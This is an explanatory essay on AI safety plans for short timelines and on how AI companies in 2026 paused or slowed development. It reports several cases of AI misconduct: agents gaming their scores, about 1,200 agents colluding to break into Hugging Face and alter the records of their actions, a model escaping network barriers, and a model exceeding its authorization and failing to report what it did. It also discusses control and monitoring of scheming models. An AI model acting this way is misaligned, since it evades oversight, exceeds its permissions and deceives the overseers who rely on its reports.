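In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, assumed that nobody would stop racing and that safety researchers would make no major breakthroughs. He set two minimum goals:

- The company must stop thieves from stealing the model, and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.
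- The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be "scheming", which means secretly working against its developers, or they must be able to stop it.

Most of his top priorities use or extend existing methods. He wanted companies to keep models reasoning in words that people can read, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary use. Other programs would monitor that reasoning and the model's actions. In case the reasoning became unreadable or misleading, companies would also develop "control", a set of precautions meant to work even if the model is scheming. They would need better tests and security, and a much better understanding of why models scheme.

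Hobbhahn gave lower priority to fundamental research, such as working out what happens inside a model. He wanted it to continue but thought relying on it was too risky with two or three years left. He also suggested that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out later, though he had not thought the idea through.

Even this plan includes slow work, because some of the security a company would need when AI automates its research could take years to build. The company would have to start before the need felt urgent.

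One reply objected that the plan left out governments, and proposed showing officials what dangerous models can do, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. Another reply said the plan paid too little attention to alignment, because control offers no protection once it fails and a company in a race might keep using a model it had caught scheming.

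A third commenter complained of "doom mentality" and thought that readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first useful AI researcher from scheming successfully, even without the other precautions. Hobbhahn agreed he had overstated the case. He meant that leaving out a top priority would create more risk than he would accept, not that catastrophe would be almost certain.

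Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he shares one of Hobbhahn's main priorities, keeping AI reasoning readable. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026, reports that Ord considers readable reasoning an extraordinary safety advantage and thinks research that traded it for more capability could be among the most harmful ever done. Preserving readable reasoning is a good candidate for funding because it helps whether timelines are short or long.

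Plans that closely follow one scenario are more fragile. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which draws on workshops with about 50 people, describes a scenario in which AI scores around 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of June 2025. Six months later, the best score on the benchmark's Verified version was still 80.9%. The miss was small, but a plan that tied every step to a date would already have been running ahead of actual AI progress.

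### Can AI do the safety research?

Both OpenAI's team and Hobbhahn hoped that AI would eventually do most of the safety research. If it could do decades of research in a year, even slow projects could finish quickly. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he wanted to hand over one type of task at a time until AI did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. People would check that they could trust each AI before using it to help align the next.

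AI can already do some safety research very well. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, published in 2026, AI agents worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. The score was how much of the gap between the weak model and the strong model's full ability the training closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents closed 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

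In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception. The agents' methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, although leading AI companies may have stronger researchers. The experiments did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

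These problems all had a score that the agents could try to raise. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents in the first experiment found ways to game their score. People can look for cheating when they know what a good answer looks like, but much of alignment research has no agreed measure of success. Leike expected AI to learn to run experiments anyway, and thought safety researchers should focus on automating the harder job of deciding which experiments would help.

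*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could mislead people unintentionally. A company might use their work to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. With a huge number of AI-written studies, people could easily miss that many share the same mistake. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they all depend on the same faulty test, the chance that all three miss it could be 10%.

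Deliberate sabotage would be worse. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could corrupt the systems it helps to build, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI to oversee AI reliably. They describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to take hacking tests separately but coordinated on an improvised message board, broke into Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions.

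A company therefore needs trustworthy AI before it can safely delegate the work of making AI trustworthy. The safety advocate Connor Leahy called OpenAI's plan fundamentally flawed for this reason, the South China Morning Post reported in 2023. He thought a human-level AI could cause havoc before anyone got it to solve safety problems. Leike's answer was to measure how good each model was at deceiving people or escaping, and compare that with how much it could help. An AI might be useful on limited tasks before it was capable enough to be very dangerous. That is plausible but depends on the order in which AI gains these abilities, which Leike acknowledged is hard to predict.

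Even a trustworthy AI researcher needs chips to run, and a company can also use it to make models more capable. Leike argued that safety would gain more from automation because fewer people work on it. Whether it does depends on how the company divides its chips between safety and capability work. Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers, 100 safety researchers and enough chips to run 2,000 AI researchers as good as its staff. Dividing the chips equally would double capability labour and raise safety labour elevenfold. Dividing them in proportion to staff would raise both 2.8-fold, so safety would grow no faster than capability. Leike's team had struggled to get chips despite a public promise to provide them.

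The prospect of AI help also changes what people should do now. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's first experiment, that they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. If AI will soon solve well-defined problems cheaply, people can do more good by working on vague problems and on ways to check AI's work. They should still do any well-defined work that is needed before they can trust AI to do it.

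### If takeoff comes sooner or later than expected

Mowshowitz's objection to plans that work only on one timeline also applies to delegating safety research to AI. If takeoff comes early, companies may not have an AI they can trust with the research. If it comes late, researchers who put off difficult work hoping AI would do it will have wasted years. A more robust plan would protect a few slow projects from quarterly budget cuts, finish the most urgent security and monitoring work first, and use AI for research only as fast as people can check the results.

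Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Slowing capability progress would also make slow projects more attractive. If a slowdown raised the chance of having four years from 20% to 40%, the slow project in the example would be worth 16 units instead of 8, which is more than the quick one is worth.

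## What did AI companies do in 2026 when they judged that safety work was falling behind?

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and withheld a finished model, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model. Each step gave safety staff more time, though most of the known delays lasted only days or weeks. Both companies also proposed rules that could slow the whole industry much more, but these were still proposals in early December 2026.

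### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its *Preparedness Framework*. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until the company had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

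OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller runs to see how the model behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to safer systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development because of safety concerns.

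The second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network barriers and reached the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026).

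That condition is more useful than a fixed length would have been because it lets the pause last as long as the repairs take. If a company pauses for exactly two weeks and the repairs take three, its staff are short of time again. The weakness is that OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough.

OpenAI also made it easier to stop work in future. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams therefore have to show that continuing is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

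### A withheld model and a review at every stage

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is not much use, but one that keeps going may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models and was worse at respecting limits.

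This is the clearest case of a safety judgement overriding a release date. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been most welcome. The timing had some political value, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump that day. But OpenAI gave up a planned product and didn't release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November.

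OpenAI also began to change what it requires before training continues. On the day it withheld the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that no company should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

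By November it had a more definite procedure, with a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next. OpenAI divides the work into three stages:

- **Research:** the model trains in isolated systems with no live internet access, because OpenAI can't yet rely on it to behave well.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for practical work, and it gains access to more systems.
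- **External deployment:** people and organisations outside the company can use it.

A single review before launch comes after the company has spent the money and told people about the product. Earlier reviews can catch a problem while there is still time to fix it, and they cover the period when the company is already using the model internally. They add time for safety work only if a failed review delays the next date. This has happened at least once, with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders have less reason to be sure it will happen again, because OpenAI runs the reviews itself and says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the decisions.

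### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic at first saw no need for such a pause. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Many of its staff were more worried. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had signed an open letter about automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

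On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second reason was the July incident. He thought a group of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

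Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Today's models show many of the problems safety researchers need to study. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In Gan's model of rival countries, delay also helps if the extra time is used well.

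His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

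Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. This was the easiest part of the plan for one company to carry out alone. Evaluators don't themselves give safety work more time, but they can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, and rivals are unlikely to honour an agreement that nobody can check.

How well evaluators can do this depends on the terms they work under. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Mowshowitz considers the commitment excellent but thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee sees, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei compared the evaluators to the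 supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company cut its testing short can publish that finding but can't postpone the launch.

### Anthropic kept accelerating

METR staff were at Anthropic studying its data when Amodei published his essay. In November, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and KSL pointed out the contrast with the essay. Anthropic had also kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. An Anthropic product manager told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

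Anthropic had not broken a promise, because the only step it had committed to taking alone involved evaluators. METR's data also stopped at the end of October, and a model takes months to build, so a slowdown that began in September might not have shown up yet. Still, the findings show that the essay changed little. Amodei thought progress was dangerously fast, but Anthropic kept contributing to that pace in the following weeks.

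On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A company can meet this threshold either by observing a large enough speed-up or by expecting one. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

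There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because in Li and colleagues' simulations, a developer that waits for clear evidence of acceleration has little time left to respond. But this wording also let Anthropic declare the threshold met without agreeing that its existing models had already caused the speed-up, which is roughly what METR believed. The declaration did not by itself change any dates. Since Anthropic loosened its policy in February, it has had less reason to avoid such announcements, but they are also less likely to create extra time for safety work.

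### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, though research continues on a smaller scale in the meantime. The company had also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model.

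Some critics suspect that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was taking credit for caution. Freedom Bunker notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus and gave protection against theft as the reason. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the delay for the essay, but the disclosure doesn't establish why the run was late. How staff spend the time matters more than the motive. If the training team was behind, it may need all six weeks to catch up.

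Anthropic's reassignment of staff is a better sign. It moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that improve its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 others. This relieves time pressure because the safety work needs less time and the next model may take longer. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said AI was finding problems on this scale across the industry. Repenning and Sterman would expect such a backlog where people have put off upkeep for years.

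Six weeks is still short compared with the acceleration. Suppose a company works at twice its old pace but stops for six weeks of the year. In the other 46 weeks it does what used to take 92, so its pace over the whole year is still 1.77 times the old one. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so the delay probably slowed it by less than this example suggests.

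### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that could slow every generation of models. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model to help develop future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of self-improvement takes. If a training run takes three months, and each model has to finish training and then wait before it can help build the next, the generation time is at least three months plus the wait.

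| Waiting period | Length of one round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 4.0 |
| 14 days | 105 days | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 151 days | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 181 days | 2.0 |

A 90-day wait would therefore halve the number of rounds. It would matter even more if AI shortened the training runs, because the wait would stay the same length. The law would then impose a fixed minimum on each round, which Ord proved keeps progress finite. The table probably exaggerates the effect, since people and older models would keep working during the wait, and a company could keep improving a model it already had.

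The wait leaves spare time only if it is longer than the checks it is meant to allow. METR's usual time-horizon measurement could take the whole 14 days, leaving no time to investigate a strange result, let alone fix the model and test it again. Sixty days could be enough for all of that.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a law. The others are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that companies must meet before they advance. Under his proposal, regulators could block training or internal use as well as a release. This would help a hurried safety team more than another report would, because someone outside the company could postpone the deadline. Mowshowitz supports the proposals but worries that companies could game the risk assessments, and he wants Amodei to explain what would give the testing and audits force.

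### A limit based on predicting text

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested a measure from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which comes directly from the pretraining loss:

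perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, which is a perplexity of about 2.5, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1. Companies might agree that none of them may go below a perplexity of 2.0 (a loss of 0.69) without proving that certain safeguards work. They would have to test their models on the same hidden text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

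Such a limit could create a lot of slack, because a company that reached it early would gain nothing until its safeguards were ready. The limit is also a single number, so it is easy to write into an agreement, and an embedded evaluator could check it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. However, he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

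OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's first objection, since GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 but hardly better at predicting text. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop just short of GPT-4's successor on this measure, OpenAI could still have built its reasoning models. Kaplan's last objection may be the most serious for safety, because a limit on pretraining alone could encourage the kind of training researchers trust least. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explains that researchers already fear models trained this way will learn to bypass restrictions when this earns a higher score. A limit based on several measures would be harder to game, but also harder for companies to agree on.

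### Competition law

An agreement among AI companies to slow development may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

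Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult, and he asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support".

They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies that share testing methods or each hire evaluators don't necessarily restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay better products looks much more like what competition law is meant to prevent, because it deprives customers of those products in the meantime. The measures that would free up the most time for safety work therefore carry the greatest legal risk. Most antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal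 exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared safety standards, but a company's lawyers may want more before it agrees to delay products.

### Investors, the White House and China

Each company also had to keep its investors. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead on 19 November. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's prospectus had described continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Elon Musk backed Amodei, saying "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Public shareholders may put more pressure on Anthropic to keep to its release schedule. But they bought their shares after the company had disclosed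 its training delay, so they have less reason to complain about it.

President Trump rejected a slowdown and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, thought the companies should manage safety risks themselves. That is hard to do if each company fears that it could fall behind its rivals if it acts alone and could be sued if it acts with them.

Opponents also argue that a slowdown would help China. Amodei takes this seriously and wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible to give them "breathing room", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He supports tighter controls on advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. He puts the lead at six to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model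 with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American models. Both figures could be right, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released.

A legal waiting period would use up some of this lead. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by a full 90 days, two waits would erase a six-month lead over Chinese companies that didn't wait. The actual loss should be smaller, because development continues during the wait and chip controls may slow the Chinese companies too. But these controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. Cooperation has begun on a smaller scale, as the White House has taken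 steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Demands for a ban

Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by repeating that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

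Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of great benefits. He also thinks careful companies can build powerful AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident of this, or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, they disagree mainly about whether China and others can be brought into an agreement; if not, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

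A permanent ban on building superintelligence would remove the deadline, so it would give safety staff far more time than any waiting period. It is also the option furthest from happening. Congress hasn't passed a ban, so for now a developer's safety staff benefit more from six weeks that their employer has granted.

### The White House deadlines

On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

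The White House announced these dates on 3 December, which left four weeks to find an auditor. The auditors may also have to start before they know the minimum standards. Short deadlines make the companies more likely to act soon, but also encourage them to choose whichever auditor is available and easy to work with. None of this gives testers more time with a model. Auditors could report that testers had too little time, but under a voluntary accord the company would decide how to respond.

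A law could go further, and one becomes more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they would still face a president who opposes strict rules. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January too, so the run could start before the minimum standards are ready and would almost certainly start before Congress passes a law.
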